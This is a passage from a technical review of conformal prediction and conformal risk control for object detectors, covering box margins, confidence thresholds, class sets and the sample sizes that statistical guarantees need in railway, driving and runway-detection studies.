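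Other methods try to combine the advantages of both. *Copula-based conformal prediction for object detection* (Cyusa Mukama, Messoudi and colleagues, 2024) models the relationship between the sides with a copula, a function that describes how several random quantities vary together. This adds a new source of error, because the guarantee fails for finite samples if the copula is wrong. A follow-up, *Hierarchical Copula-based Conformal Prediction and Exact Validity via Nested Prediction Regions* (Cyusa Mukama, Messoudi and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges this problem and adds a second calibration step to correct for it.

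### Results on railway signals

The first railway study, *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023), used 1,395 images from 25 videos of French lines, including 700 for calibration and 395 for testing. Without added margins, only 10.6% of the detected signals lay entirely inside their predicted boxes. Such a low figure is to be expected, because a detector that aims for the exact outline will place each side slightly too far in about as often as slightly too far out. If the sides were independent, all four would be far enough out only one time in 16.

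With α = 0.1 and a separate margin for each side, coverage rose to 92.1% for additive margins and 89.4% for proportional ones. The 89.4% is consistent with the guarantee because it comes from a single calibration set. The proportional margins were 22% of the box's width on the left and 21% on the right, and 37% of its height at the top and 21% at the bottom. Together they multiplied the box's area by 2.26.

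Later in 2023, Andéol and colleagues introduced the single maximum score in the larger railway study, with 3,414 images, and compared it with separate margins. With pretrained detectors, they used 1,914 images for calibration and 1,500 for testing. They measured enlargement as the square root of the ratio of areas, so a value of 1.5 means a box becomes roughly 1.5 times as wide and high. With DiffusionDet, their most accurate detector, separate additive margins gave an enlargement of 1.88 and covered 96% of the matched signals. The single maximum score gave an enlargement of 1.53 and covered 92%, closer to the target of 90%.

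The study attributes the excess coverage of separate margins to the Bonferroni correction, but this cannot be the whole explanation. The single maximum score needs no such correction and should give close to 90% coverage on average, yet all the detectors in the study exceeded 90% with it, and one reached 99%. Perhaps the calibration images contained harder signals than the test images, or some detectors had too few matched boxes for a stable estimate.

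### Several classes of object

A road vehicle must detect several kinds of object, and a good average across them can hide poor results for one. Calibrating each class separately fixes this, but the detector may misclassify an object and apply the wrong margin.

Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, deal with this by using conformal prediction twice. The first step produces a set of possible classes that contains the true class at least 99% of the time. They set a minimum probability for each class, based on the probabilities the detector assigns to that class for calibration objects that belong to it. A new detection's set includes every class whose probability reaches the minimum for that class. The second step applies the largest margin that any class in the set requires.

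Suppose the detector assigns a probability of 0.50 to "pedestrian", 0.20 to "bicycle" and 0.02 to "motorcycle", and the limit for all three is 0.05. The set then contains "pedestrian" and "bicycle", because only their probabilities are above the limit. If pedestrians need a margin of 10 pixels and bicycles 16, the box gets the larger margin of 16 pixels. The guarantee therefore also covers objects that the detector finds but classifies wrongly.

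If each class set is right 99% of the time and each margin 90% of the time, Timans and colleagues conclude that both are right at least 0.99 × 0.90 = 89.1% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two kinds of error are independent. In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026), Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues argue that independence is unlikely, because a distant or half-hidden object is harder both to classify and to locate. They show that the bound still holds if correct class sets and correct margins tend to occur together.

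At these risk levels, the disagreement has little practical effect. However the errors are related, the probability that either step fails is at most 1% + 10% = 11%, so both steps succeed with probability at least 89%.

Timans and colleagues tested their method on everyday photographs (the COCO dataset) and on two street-scene datasets, Cityscapes and BDD100K. Their margins have an outer and an inner limit, and each edge of the true box should lie between them. On COCO, their simplest method covered 88% to 89% of the boxes with four detectors, just below the target of 90%. Two common uncertainty estimates without conformal calibration covered only 21% and 8%.

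They also report one-sided margins 2% to 5% tighter than the railway method's, depending on the detector. But coverage was also 2 to 4 percentage points lower, so the comparison does not show that their method uses the data better.

### Margins that adapt to difficulty

A fixed margin can meet the coverage guarantee on average without covering all object sizes equally well. On BDD100K, Timans and colleagues found that fixed margins were large enough for small objects but covered far too few large ones. Their best remedy was an ensemble, a group of detectors run on the same image, with a wider margin wherever the detectors' predictions for the position of a side differ. This made coverage more even across object sizes, but the margins were somewhat larger on average, and an onboard computer would have to run several networks for every image.

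Ries and colleagues avoid this cost by training a single network to estimate its own uncertainty σ for each side of a box. They divide every calibration error by σ before sorting:

s = |predicted coordinate − true coordinate| / σ

For a new box, the margin on each side is the chosen score multiplied by the σ estimated for that side. If the score is 2.5, a side with σ = 2 pixels gets a margin of 5 pixels, and one with σ = 8 pixels gets 20. The guarantee holds even if the estimates of σ are inaccurate, because the calibration still scales the margins until they cover enough boxes. Inaccurate estimates do make the margins less efficient.

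The tests were repeated on 100 random splits of each dataset, with 80% of the data used for calibration. KITTI and BDD contain ordinary driving scenes, and CODA contains unusual ones. The overlap in the table is the IoU between the true box and the outer enlarged box.

| Dataset | Coverage, fixed margins | Coverage, scaled margins | Overlap, fixed margins | Overlap, scaled margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
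| KITTI | 75% | 72% | 75.0% | 80.4% |
| BDD | 74% | 72% | 43.2% | 46.2% |
| CODA | 72% | 70% | 44.8% | 50.6% |

Scaled margins fit the objects better on all three datasets but covered slightly fewer of them. For CODA, Ries and colleagues used a detector they had trained on BDD. Coverage stayed above the guaranteed level because the calibration boxes also came from CODA. A manufacturer therefore cannot infer from this result what happens when conditions change after calibration.

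The coverage figures look low for α = 0.1 because the study applies α to each coordinate, which guarantees only 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 60% coverage for a whole box. A 90% guarantee for the box would require α = 0.025 per coordinate and wider margins. On KITTI, with class sets included, halving α to 0.05 raised coverage with scaled margins from 76% to 88% and lowered the overlap from 76.7% to 70.2%.

Class-by-class calibration also needs more data. Ries and colleagues cite a recommendation of about 1,000 calibration samples per class, and some classes in their datasets had fewer. Rare kinds of road user therefore tend to have the least reliable margins.

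### When a larger box causes harm

In aircraft landing, the size of the margin matters as well as its coverage. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) consider a three-stage system in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*. A detector finds the runway and crops the image around it, a second network locates features such as the four corners, and a third stage calculates the aircraft's position from them. If the crop contains fewer than three corners, the position becomes unreliable. If the crop is too large, the second stage locates the corners less precisely.

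The usual mean average precision (mAP) can count a box as correct when it overlaps the runway almost perfectly but cuts off a corner. Conformal mAP counts a detection as correct only if it meets the intersection-over-union (IoU) requirement and contains the whole runway. Enlarging a box makes containment more likely but can reduce the IoU, so the measure penalises boxes that are too small or far too large.

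The experiments used two small YOLO detectors trained on synthetic images from LARD, a dataset of runway approaches. The margins were calibrated and tested on a mixture of real and synthetic images. Setting α = 0.3 allows the enlarged box to cut off part of the runway in three detections out of ten. That error rate is useful for comparing methods but far too high for landing an aircraft.

The margins covered between 73.9% and 77.1% of the runways, more than the required 70%, probably because of the Bonferroni correction. For YOLOv5, the additive margins were 11.8 pixels on the left, 5.8 at the top, 8.9 on the right and 8.5 at the bottom. With a single maximum score, the error-prone left side would also have widened the top margin.

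Without margins, YOLOv5 had a mAP of 96.9% but a conformal mAP of only 0.8%. Additive margins raised the conformal mAP to 56.9% but lowered the ordinary mAP to 92.7%, because some enlarged boxes no longer overlapped the runway closely enough. With a lower α, the boxes would contain more runways, but the crops would be larger. Zouzou and colleagues acknowledge that every image in LARD contains a single runway, so the results do not show how enlarged boxes interact when several objects are close together.

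Runways that the detector misses lower conformal mAP because they lower recall. But like ordinary average precision, conformal mAP does not give the miss rate at the confidence threshold used in flight.

### Objects that the detector never finds

Guarantees for matched boxes leave out missed objects, as Andéol et al. and Timans et al. both acknowledge. The share of all objects that end up inside an enlarged box is therefore the detector's recall multiplied by the coverage. If a detector finds 95% of the signals and the margins cover 90% of those, the boxes contain 85.5% of all signals. With the same guarantee of 90% coverage, a detector that finds only 40% of the signals produces boxes that contain 36% of them.

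The matching rule affects the guarantee too. Suppose the predicted box for a signal 20 pixels wide has the right size but is d pixels too far to one side. Its IoU with the true box is (20 − d) / (20 + d). A rule that requires an IoU of at least 0.3 accepts boxes up to 10 pixels off, while a rule that requires 0.8 accepts only those up to 2 pixels off. The stricter rule removes the largest errors from the calibration data and so gives much smaller margins, although the detector has not improved. The signals with poorly placed boxes count as misses, and the guarantee no longer covers them.

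Raising the confidence threshold can have a similar effect. It tends to remove detections of distant and half-hidden signals first, and these often have the least accurate boxes. The remaining boxes need a smaller margin, so a detector that misses more signals may appear more precise.

The guarantee applies only when a detection is correct, and the system cannot check this in operation. The program adds the same margin to the box around a platform lamp mistaken for a signal as to the box around a real signal.

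This kind of guarantee is still useful where another part of the system limits missed detections, or where missing an object does no harm but cropping it badly does. It cannot support a claim that a train's detection system will detect the signals.

### Conformal risk control

To include missed objects, the guarantee must apply to whole images rather than to matched boxes. De Grancey and colleagues tried this in 2022, scoring each image by the smallest margin at which the enlarged boxes entirely covered at least 75% of the true ones. According to Ries and colleagues, De Grancey's team found guarantees for single coordinates and boxes better suited to locating pedestrians.

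Under the 75% rule, an image with one, two or three objects passes only if the enlarged boxes cover all of them. An image with two signals, one of them uncovered, counts as a complete failure. Conformal risk control (CRC), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, allows partial failures by replacing the yes-or-no test of coverage with a loss, a number that measures how badly the output fails on an image.

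Let λ be the margin and R̂ₙ(λ) the average loss over n calibration images at that margin. If the loss can never exceed B, CRC chooses the smallest margin that satisfies

λ̂ = inf { λ : n/(n + 1) · R̂ₙ(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α }

The expected loss on a new image is then at most α:

E[loss of the new image at margin λ̂] ≤ α

Taylor and colleagues list the conditions for guaranteed coverage. The images must be exchangeable. The loss must have an upper limit, never increase as the margin grows, and fall within the permitted level at the largest margin.

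The proof resembles the one for boxes. Let λ* be the smallest margin at which the average loss over all n + 1 images, including the new one, is at most α. Because the images are exchangeable, the expected loss on the new image at λ* equals the expected average, so it is also at most α. The formula for λ̂ replaces the new image's unknown loss with its worst possible value B, which makes λ̂ at least as large as λ*. Since a larger margin cannot increase the loss, the expected loss on the new image at λ̂ is also at most α.

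With B = 1 and α = 0.1, the average calibration loss may be at most 9.91% for 999 calibration images and 9.09% for 99. If each image contains one object and the loss is 1 when the object is uncovered and 0 otherwise, at most 99 of the 999 objects may be uncovered. This gives the 900th score again, so split conformal prediction is a special case of CRC.

#### Whole boxes or most of their area

Andéol and colleagues compare two losses for railway signals. The box loss is the share of true boxes in an image that the enlarged boxes do not cover completely. The area loss is the average share of each true box's area left uncovered. If an image contains four signals, with three fully covered and one 80% covered, the box loss is 0.25 and the area loss is 0.05.

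The choice greatly affects the margins. With DiffusionDet, α = 0.1 and additive margins, the 75% rule required an average enlargement of 9.83, and the researchers describe this as unusable in practice. The box loss reduced the average to 3.22, and the area loss reduced it to 1.56.

The smaller margin gives a weaker guarantee. An average area loss of 10% may mean that every signal has a tenth of its area uncovered, or that one signal in ten is completely uncovered and the rest are fully covered. Even a small uncovered part may contain the lit lamp. If the next program needs the whole signal, a bound on average area loss is unsuitable because it doesn't limit how many signals are partly uncovered.

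Both losses also count coverage by any combination of boxes. In the earlier example of a near signal, a discarded distant signal and a platform lamp, the box around the lamp could grow until it included the distant signal. The loss would then be zero, although the detector had not recognised the signal. False alarms do not increase either loss, and images without signals count as zero. If 40% of the images contained no signal, an average loss of 10% over all images would allow an average of 16.7% over the images with signals.

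#### Detectors compared with and without their misses

The larger railway study allows a direct comparison between a guarantee for matched boxes and one that includes every signal. The last three columns give the average enlargement for additive margins at α = 0.1, and the first of these columns uses the single maximum score.

| Detector | Average precision | Matched boxes only | All signals, box loss | All signals, area loss |
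|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m, pretrained | 0.23 | 1.35 | impossible | impossible |
| DETR, pretrained | 0.29 | 1.81 | impossible | impossible |
| DiffusionDet, pretrained | 0.45 | 1.53 | 3.22 | 1.56 |
| YOLOv5m, fine-tuned | 0.36 | 1.33 | 13.06 | 12.25 |
| DETR, fine-tuned | 0.42 | 1.61 | 3.36 | 2.16 |

The fine-tuned YOLOv5m is the best detector in the study when only matched boxes are counted. It outputs few boxes, but they are accurate, so its margins are small. When missed signals are also counted, it needs by far the largest margins of the three detectors that can meet the target.

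An image with signals but no predicted box has a loss of 1 at every margin. With 1,914 calibration images, the CRC formula allows a total loss of at most 190.5, so 191 such images make the target impossible to meet.

These detectors are several years old, and newer ones should miss fewer signals. But a margin still cannot restore a detection that the confidence threshold has removed, and the study fixes that threshold before it calculates any margin. Sequential conformal risk control (SeqCRC) therefore calibrates the threshold too, before it calibrates the margins.

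## Limiting the share of objects missed

Many users set the confidence threshold to a round value such as 0.3 or 0.5. Conformal risk control (CRC) can instead calculate the threshold from calibration images, so that the average share of missed objects stays at or below a chosen risk level α.

### Calculating the threshold

The calculation is the same as for a margin, except that engineers vary the threshold. Lowering it keeps more detections, so the share of missed objects falls or stays the same. CRC selects the highest threshold that meets the limit, because a lower one would add false alarms.

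Suppose there are 2,500 calibration images, the loss for each image is the share of its objects that the detector misses, and α = 0.02. CRC assumes the worst possible loss, 1, for the new image. The losses of all 2,501 images can total at most 0.02 × 2,501 = 50.02, which leaves 49.02 for the calibration images. The detector would nearly reach this limit if it missed the only signal in 49 images, or one of four signals in 196 images.

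Andéol and colleagues begin their sequential conformal risk control (SeqCRC) with this step, and they also mainly average over images. They point out that treating objects as the samples would assume that objects in the same image are independent.

### Counting detections or matching them

The guarantee depends on what the loss counts as a miss. SeqCRC's experiments set the threshold with two losses that compare only the number of detections with the number of objects. The stricter one is 1 if the program keeps fewer detections than objects, and 0 otherwise. The milder one is the shortfall divided by the number of objects. Taylor and colleagues instead require each object to have a matching detection with an IoU of at least 0.5.

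The earlier example of two signals and a platform lamp shows the difference. The detector gives the near signal a score of 0.82, the lamp 0.35 and the distant signal 0.22.

| Threshold | Detections kept | Strict count loss | Mild count loss | Matching loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | near signal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | near signal, lamp | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | near signal, lamp, distant signal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

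At a threshold of 0.3, the program keeps two detections and the image contains two signals, so both count losses are zero even though the program misses the distant signal. A bound on a count loss therefore does not limit the miss rate.

Andéol and colleagues chose count losses because the most confident boxes usually lie close to real objects. With their detectors and photographs, they found they did not need to check the boxes' positions at this stage. They acknowledge that this may not hold elsewhere and suggest, but did not test, losses that take position into account. One requires a box that contains the whole object. Because few predicted boxes do, they recommend first adding a fixed margin to the boxes.

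Engineers must also decide which confusions between classes count as misses. Taylor and colleagues group the classes into vehicles, two-wheelers and people, so a car labelled as a truck still counts as found. Putting red and green railway signals in one group would be dangerous.

### Targets that no threshold can meet

A threshold can only select from the detections that the network outputs. Taylor and colleagues kept every detection from YOLOv8x, a large detector from 2023, with a score of at least 0.001, and 11% to 18% of the objects still had no match. This detector can therefore meet a limit of 20% on missed objects, but not one of 10%. More calibration data would not help, because no threshold would recover the missing detections.

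CRC's formula may then have no solution. In that case, SeqCRC uses the lowest threshold by convention, so the program returns a number even if the limit is unattainable. Engineers must check separately that the calibration loss at that threshold is low enough.

The guarantee for the threshold also requires the loss at the lowest threshold to be at most α on every image. A matching loss can easily violate this condition, because one image whose only signal the detector never finds is enough. The expected loss can then exceed α, but by at most the probability that the calibration images and the new image together have an average loss above α even at the lowest threshold. With α at 10% and thousands of independent images, this probability is negligible if the detector leaves 1% of objects undetected, but substantial if it leaves 9.9% undetected.

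### Threshold, margins and class sets in sequence

A usable detection also needs a box that contains the object and the right class. SeqCRC therefore calibrates three settings, each with its own risk level:

1. Choose the confidence threshold with risk level α_cnf.
2. With the threshold fixed, choose the smallest box margin that meets the risk level α_loc.
3. With the same threshold, choose the smallest class sets that meet the risk level α_cls.

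The last two steps are independent of each other, but both depend on the first, because the threshold determines which boxes are available for each object. Calibrating all three settings on the same images is a problem because the first step adapts the threshold to those images and not to the new one. The new image is then no longer exchangeable with the calibration images when the margin is chosen.

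#### Two estimates of the threshold

One solution is to use separate images for each step, but this leaves fewer for both. Andéol and colleagues instead calculate two thresholds from the same images. They assume a loss of 1 for the new image to get the cautious threshold, and a loss of 0 to get the optimistic one. With 2,500 images and α_cnf = 0.02, the calibration losses can total at most 49.02 for the cautious threshold and 50.02 for the optimistic one. The optimistic threshold is therefore equal or slightly higher, and keeps the same detections or fewer.

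SeqCRC calibrates the margin with the optimistic threshold but uses the cautious one in operation. The margin therefore has to work with the smaller selection of boxes, while the vehicle has at least as many boxes available.

The proof compares these settings with an ideal pair that nobody can calculate in practice, because it uses the new image's true losses:

- The ideal threshold t* is the highest one at which all 2,501 images together meet α_cnf. It lies between the cautious and the optimistic threshold.
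- The ideal margin m* is the smallest one at which all 2,501 images together meet α_loc when the threshold is t*. The calibrated margin is at least as wide, because it was chosen with fewer boxes and a worst-case loss for the new image.
- In operation, the program has at least as many boxes as with t* and margins at least as wide as m*, so its loss is no higher than with the ideal pair.
- The ideal pair treats all 2,501 images alike. The expected loss on the new image is therefore the same as on any other, and is at most α_loc.

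The same argument applies to class sets. The theorem requires independent images from one distribution, and α_loc and α_cls must each be at least α_cnf + 1/(n + 1). With n = 2,500 images and α_cnf = 0.02, that minimum is 0.0204.

The first step also checks that the later steps are possible. For each threshold, it calculates the box loss with the widest permitted margin and the class loss with all classes in every set. It then uses the largest of the three average losses to choose the threshold.

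A joint guarantee follows by adding the risk levels:

E[max(box loss, class loss)] ≤ α_loc + α_cls

If each of the two tasks is allowed a risk of 0.05, the expected value of the larger loss is at most 0.10. Engineers may divide the total differently, for example by allowing more risk for the harder task, but they must do so before they see the calibration data.

This joint guarantee does not ensure that each object has its own detection. SeqCRC may assign several objects to the same detection, and a wide margin can then cover them all.

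#### Losses that do not fall steadily

The proof assumes that adding detections never increases a loss. This holds for the count losses but can fail for the box and class losses, because a new detection may change which box SeqCRC assigns to an object.

Suppose a box contains a whole signal but has a probability of only 0.5 for the signal's true class. Lowering the threshold adds a second box, which cuts off half the signal but has a probability of 0.6 for that class. If the assignment depends on the class, the signal is reassigned to the second box and the box loss rises.

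The remedy is to replace the loss with an upper bound that never rises as the threshold falls. At each threshold, the bound is the highest loss at that threshold or any lower one. In this invented example, the loss at a threshold of 0.3 raises the bound at 0.4:

| Threshold | Original loss | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

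The guarantee holds again, but the margins are wider and the class sets larger. Andéol and colleagues found that the losses behaved worst at thresholds close to zero, where the program keeps many nearly worthless detections. They therefore discard every detection with a score below 0.001 before calibration, which makes the bounds much tighter.

### Results on everyday photographs

Andéol and colleagues tested SeqCRC on the 5,000 validation images of COCO, using half for calibration and half for testing. They set α_cnf = 0.02, α_loc = 0.05 and α_cls = 0.05. The detector DETR produced an average of 26.4 detections per image with the strict count loss and 18.9 with the mild one. The losses on the test images were 0.019 and 0.018, just within the limit of 0.02.

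COCO images contain about seven labelled objects on average, so most of the 26.4 detections do not correspond to a separate labelled object. A train that braked for every detection could not run with such a threshold. Another part of the system would have to filter out the false alarms, and the guarantee would not cover any real signal that it discarded by mistake.

#### Small boxes or small class sets

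The results for boxes and classes depend heavily on how SeqCRC assigns objects to detections. The table gives the best results for DETR under four assignment rules, at a total risk level of 0.1. COCO has 80 classes.

| Detection assigned to each object | Average box enlargement | Average classes per set |
|---|---|---|
| The one that needs the smallest margin | 1.06 | 44.3 |
| The one with the highest probability for the true class | 15.2 | 1.04 |
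| A weighted mixture of both | 1.40 | 8.7 |
| The one with the best generalised IoU | 29.1 | 46.8 |

No rule for matching detections to objects gives both the smallest boxes and the smallest class sets. If the rule picks the detection whose box needs the smallest margin to cover a cup, it may pick the box around the whole table, whose class set must be very large to include "cup". If the rule picks the detection with the highest probability for "cup", that detection may be at the other end of the table, so its box must expand across the picture. Generalised IoU, which extends IoU to boxes that do not overlap, gives poor results for both boxes and class sets because it is not closely related to either loss.

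A weaker guarantee eases the conflict. When the researchers doubled the total risk level to 0.2, the mixed rule gave an enlargement of 1.04 and an average of 0.91 classes per detection. An average below one means some detections have an empty class set, so the next program must handle detections without a class.

#### A software fault that the guarantee did not reveal

The published results suggest that YOLOv8 keeps fewer detections than DETR but needs much larger margins. Taylor and colleagues repeated four of the YOLOv8x experiments with the original code and obtained much smaller margins. In one experiment the enlargement was 1.24 instead of 4.54, and in another it was 1.30 instead of 3.87. In both, the number of detections was almost the same as in the original study.

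The cause is probably a fault in the program that converts YOLO's output. When the program processes images of different sizes together, it adds borders to make them the same size but does not subtract the borders from the box coordinates, so the boxes end up in the wrong place. Taylor's team measured an average precision of 45.1% when the program processed images one at a time, and 10.7% when it processed eight together. Repeating one experiment with groups of eight on a smaller set of images raised the enlargement from 1.24 to 4.70, close to the published value.

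In the published version of that experiment, the guarantee held despite the fault. The average box loss was 0.049, within the limit of 0.05, because calibration had widened the margins enough to compensate for the misplaced boxes. Meeting a conformal bound is therefore no evidence that the software works correctly, so engineers also need to examine the size of the margins.

#### Dependence on the labels

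The guarantee is relative to the labels that people have drawn, and COCO's labels are inconsistent. Andéol and colleagues describe shelves on which some books have their own box and others share one, and a statue labelled as a person. If the detector does not reproduce such choices, SeqCRC needs larger margins to meet the limit. Missing labels are more dangerous in transport, because if annotators overlook distant signals in railway images, the calculation does not count the detector's failure to find them.

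COCO's validation images may also have influenced how the detectors were developed, which would make those images easier for the detectors than new ones. Andéol's team acknowledges that this could violate the theorem's assumption.

Andéol and Masséna (2025) apply SeqCRC to railway signals in *Sequential Conformal Risk Control for Safe Railway Signaling Detection*. The earlier railway work calibrated box margins at a fixed threshold, while this paper calibrates the threshold, boxes and classes in sequence. To support a safety argument about missed signals, the threshold step would need a loss that requires detections to match real signals, because with a loss based only on the number of detections, a detected platform lamp can make up for a missed signal.

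### Bounds with a stated confidence

CRC limits the average loss over possible calibration sets. For example, with α = 0.02 and 2,500 independent images, each with a loss of 0 or 1, the true loss rate at the chosen threshold usually lies between 1.4% and 2.6%, and it exceeds 2% for almost half of all calibration sets.

In 2021, Bates and colleagues introduced risk-controlling prediction sets, which keep the true loss within the limit with a stated probability. Li, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Towards PAC Multi-Object Detection and Tracking*, apply a guarantee of this kind to object detectors. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct":

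P(true error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the highest acceptable error rate, and δ is the accepted probability that an unrepresentative calibration set leads to a threshold whose error rate exceeds ε.

If each calibration sample is either a success or a failure, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. The method finds the largest number k for which

P(Binomial(n, ε) ≤ k) ≤ δ

and then chooses the highest threshold with at most k failures. For n = 2,500, ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, k is 38, whereas CRC would permit 49 failures. A detector with a true error rate of 2% would fail 50 times on average, and would fail 38 times or fewer in less than 5% of calibration sets.

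Trying many thresholds on the same data does not weaken this guarantee, because raising the threshold can only add failures. If the method chose a threshold with a true error rate above ε, then a lower threshold with an error rate of exactly ε would also have had at most k failures, which has probability at most δ.

#### Combining the parts of a detector

Li and colleagues use Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions of the image and then determines the class and exact position of the object in each. They calibrate the proposals, the classes and the positions separately and add up the permitted error rates.

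They tested the method on people and cars in COCO, using 2,476 images for calibration and another 2,476 for testing. They set δ = 10⁻⁵ and the overall limit at ε = 0.2. The measured error rate was 0.097, well below the limit, but the limit was looser than necessary. The limits for the three parts were 0.03, 0.01 and 0.06, which add up to only 0.13 even when the error rate for proposals is counted twice, as it is in the paper's theorem.

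The real probability of a misleading calibration set may be much higher than the stated δ of one in 100,000. The binomial formula requires independent samples, but the study calibrated the proposals on 6,565 objects from 2,476 images, and objects in the same image may not be independent.

Faster R-CNN outputs a finite number of proposals, and some objects get no proposal. Li's team notes that no threshold can remove the resulting error, so the permitted error rate for proposals cannot be arbitrarily small. A guarantee with stated confidence therefore has the same lower limit as conformal risk control (CRC).

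#### Testing many settings at once

The argument about trying many thresholds fails if the loss can rise as well as fall. *Learn then Test* (2021) handles such losses by testing, for each combination of settings, the hypothesis that its true loss is above the limit. If the calibration data provide strong enough evidence against the hypothesis, the method rejects it and accepts the settings as safe.

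Testing many combinations increases the chance of accepting an unsafe one by luck, so each test must be stricter. Suppose engineers have 2,500 images and want a loss of at most 10% with 95% confidence. If they test a single combination using the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, it passes if its measured loss is at most 7.6%. If they test 1,000 combinations and use the Bonferroni correction, the permitted error probability for each falls to 0.05/1,000, and a combination passes only if its measured loss is at most 5.5%.

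Testing the combinations in a fixed order can avoid this penalty. Each test then uses the full 5%, and testing stops at the first failure. The order must not depend on the data used for the tests, so *Learn then Test* describes a version that learns a promising order from a separate part of the data.

The method can also control several losses at once by accepting a combination only if it passes the test for each loss. In its detection experiment, *Learn then Test* controls recall, the average IoU and how often the class sets contain the true class. The class measure averages over all predicted objects, and a detection that matches no real object counts as an error. Controlling this measure therefore also limits false alarms to some extent.

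### Limiting false alarms as well

A detector that keeps every detection has the lowest possible miss rate, so meeting a limit on misses alone is little evidence that a detector is useful. Taylor and colleagues found that meeting a 20% limit on misses could result in anywhere from 1.6 to 117 false alarms per image, depending on the weather and light.

The natural measure of false alarms is their share among all kept detections, which equals one minus precision. This share is hard to control because lowering the threshold can either raise or reduce it. In the earlier example for average precision, the program adds two correct detections, then a false one, then another correct one. The share of false alarms is 0% after each of the first two detections, rises to 33% after the third and falls to 25% after the fourth.

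Andéol and colleagues report that their remedy for unsteady losses generally fails for false alarms. The upper bound at any threshold must be at least as high as the loss at the lowest threshold, where nearly all detections may be false. The bound is then close to 100% at every threshold, so no threshold can meet a useful limit. SeqCRC therefore guarantees nothing about false alarms. In one of the study's examples, the detector labels the moon as a kite, and this does not count as an error.

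The number of false alarms per image is easier to handle because it never increases as the threshold rises. CRC can limit it if the detector has a maximum number of detections per image. With a maximum of 300 detections, a calibration set of 2,500 images and a limit of one false alarm per image on average, the average number of false alarms on the calibration images may be at most (2,501 − 300) / 2,500 = 0.88.

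This calculation gives the lowest permissible threshold, and the limit on misses gives the highest. If the lowest is 0.25 and the highest is 0.4, any threshold between them meets both limits. If the lowest is 0.5 and the highest is 0.2, no threshold meets both, so engineers must relax a limit or improve the detector.

#### Attempts in medicine

Most attempts to control both missed objects and false detections come from medical imaging. According to Andéol and colleagues, in 2024 Blot and colleagues used the approach from *Learn then Test* to control precision and recall together when counting ovarian follicles.

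*Statistical Management of the False Discovery Rate in Medical Instance Segmentation* (2025) uses CRC to limit both the share of false detections and the share of missed objects. In one test with Mask R-CNN, both stayed below a limit of 25%, whether the calibration set was as large as the test set or only a ninth of its size. These results are encouraging, but the standard CRC proof covers the share of false detections only if the loss is first made monotone. A limit of 25% is also far too loose for a transport system.

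The number of false alarms also depends on which objects the labels include. Taylor and colleagues cite a study by Hulsman and colleagues, who used CRC to set the threshold for a detector of lung nodules. With a 10% limit on misses, the detector produced 2.25 false alarms per scan when the labels included only nodules that at least three readers had marked. When the readers agreed less on the labels, it produced 118 per scan. Railway engineers similarly have to decide whether to include a signal half hidden by leaves in the calibration data.

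#### Setting a price for false alarms

Taylor and colleagues propose choosing the balance directly. The user specifies r, the number of false alarms that are acceptable to avoid one miss. If a detection has probability p of being a real object, keeping it causes an expected 1 − p false alarms, and discarding it causes an expected p misses, each worth r false alarms. Keeping it is therefore the better choice if

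1 − p ≤ r · p, or equivalently p ≥ 1/(1 + r)

When a miss counts as much as ten false alarms (r = 10), the program keeps any detection with at least a 9.1% probability of being real. In the study, choosing a threshold by the F1 score, a common measure that gives precision and recall equal weight, corresponded to r ≈ 1.8. Tuning a pedestrian detector this way therefore treats a missed pedestrian as less serious than two false alarms.

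The rule minimises an expected cost but does not guarantee a maximum miss rate. Taylor's team plans to add this guarantee by using CRC to find the smallest r that keeps misses within a set limit, then applying either that value or the user's choice, whichever is larger. The rule also needs accurate probabilities. The team estimated them from clear and adverse driving scenes, but in a separate set of fog images, 17% of the detections with estimated probabilities near the 9.1% cut-off were real. In fog, the program would therefore discard some real objects that the user's choice of r required it to keep.

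## How much independent data a guarantee needs and how far detectors fall short

Most of the experiments described so far allowed error rates between 2% and 30%. Many transport targets are thousands or millions of times stricter. Showing that a detector meets a stricter target takes more data, even if the detector makes no mistakes in the test.

### Tests without a single failure

Suppose a detector succeeds in all n of its independent test cases. If its true failure rate were α, the probability of such a clean result would be (1 − α)ⁿ, and a higher failure rate would make it even less likely. To claim with confidence 1 − δ that the failure rate is below α, engineers need this probability to be at most δ:

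(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, and therefore n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

The inequality changes direction because ln(1 − α) is negative. For α = 0.01 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), n must be at least 298.07, so the test needs 299 cases. At the same confidence, n is close to 3/α when α is small.

Conformal risk control (CRC) has a minimum of its own. The loss of 1 that its formula assumes for the new image contributes 1/(n + 1) even if the loss on every calibration image is zero. The risk level can therefore never be lower than that:

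α ≥ 1/(n + 1), and therefore n ≥ 1/α − 1

| Limit α | Cases without failure, 95% confidence | Minimum for CRC |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 99 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 999 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 9,999 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 99,999 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2,995,731 | 999,999 |
| 10⁻⁷ | about 30 million | about 10 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | about 300 million | about 100 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 3 billion | about 1 billion |

Conformal risk control (CRC) needs only a third of the data because it bounds an average over all possible calibration sets. After 99 cases without a failure, a team could claim with only 63% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

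The numbers in the middle column are also minimums, because they assume the detector never fails during the test. At α = 10⁻², the required number of cases rises from 299 to 473 if the detector fails once, and to 628 if it fails twice. A detector must also be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing without a failure. That chance is only 22% if its true failure rate is half the limit, and 74% if it is a tenth of the limit.

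The choice of formula matters more as the limit gets smaller. Hoeffding's inequality, which Pai uses for a miss rate near 10%, would require about 1.5 million clean cases for α = 10⁻³, 500 times the number in the table. It does not account for how little the number of failures varies when failures are rare.

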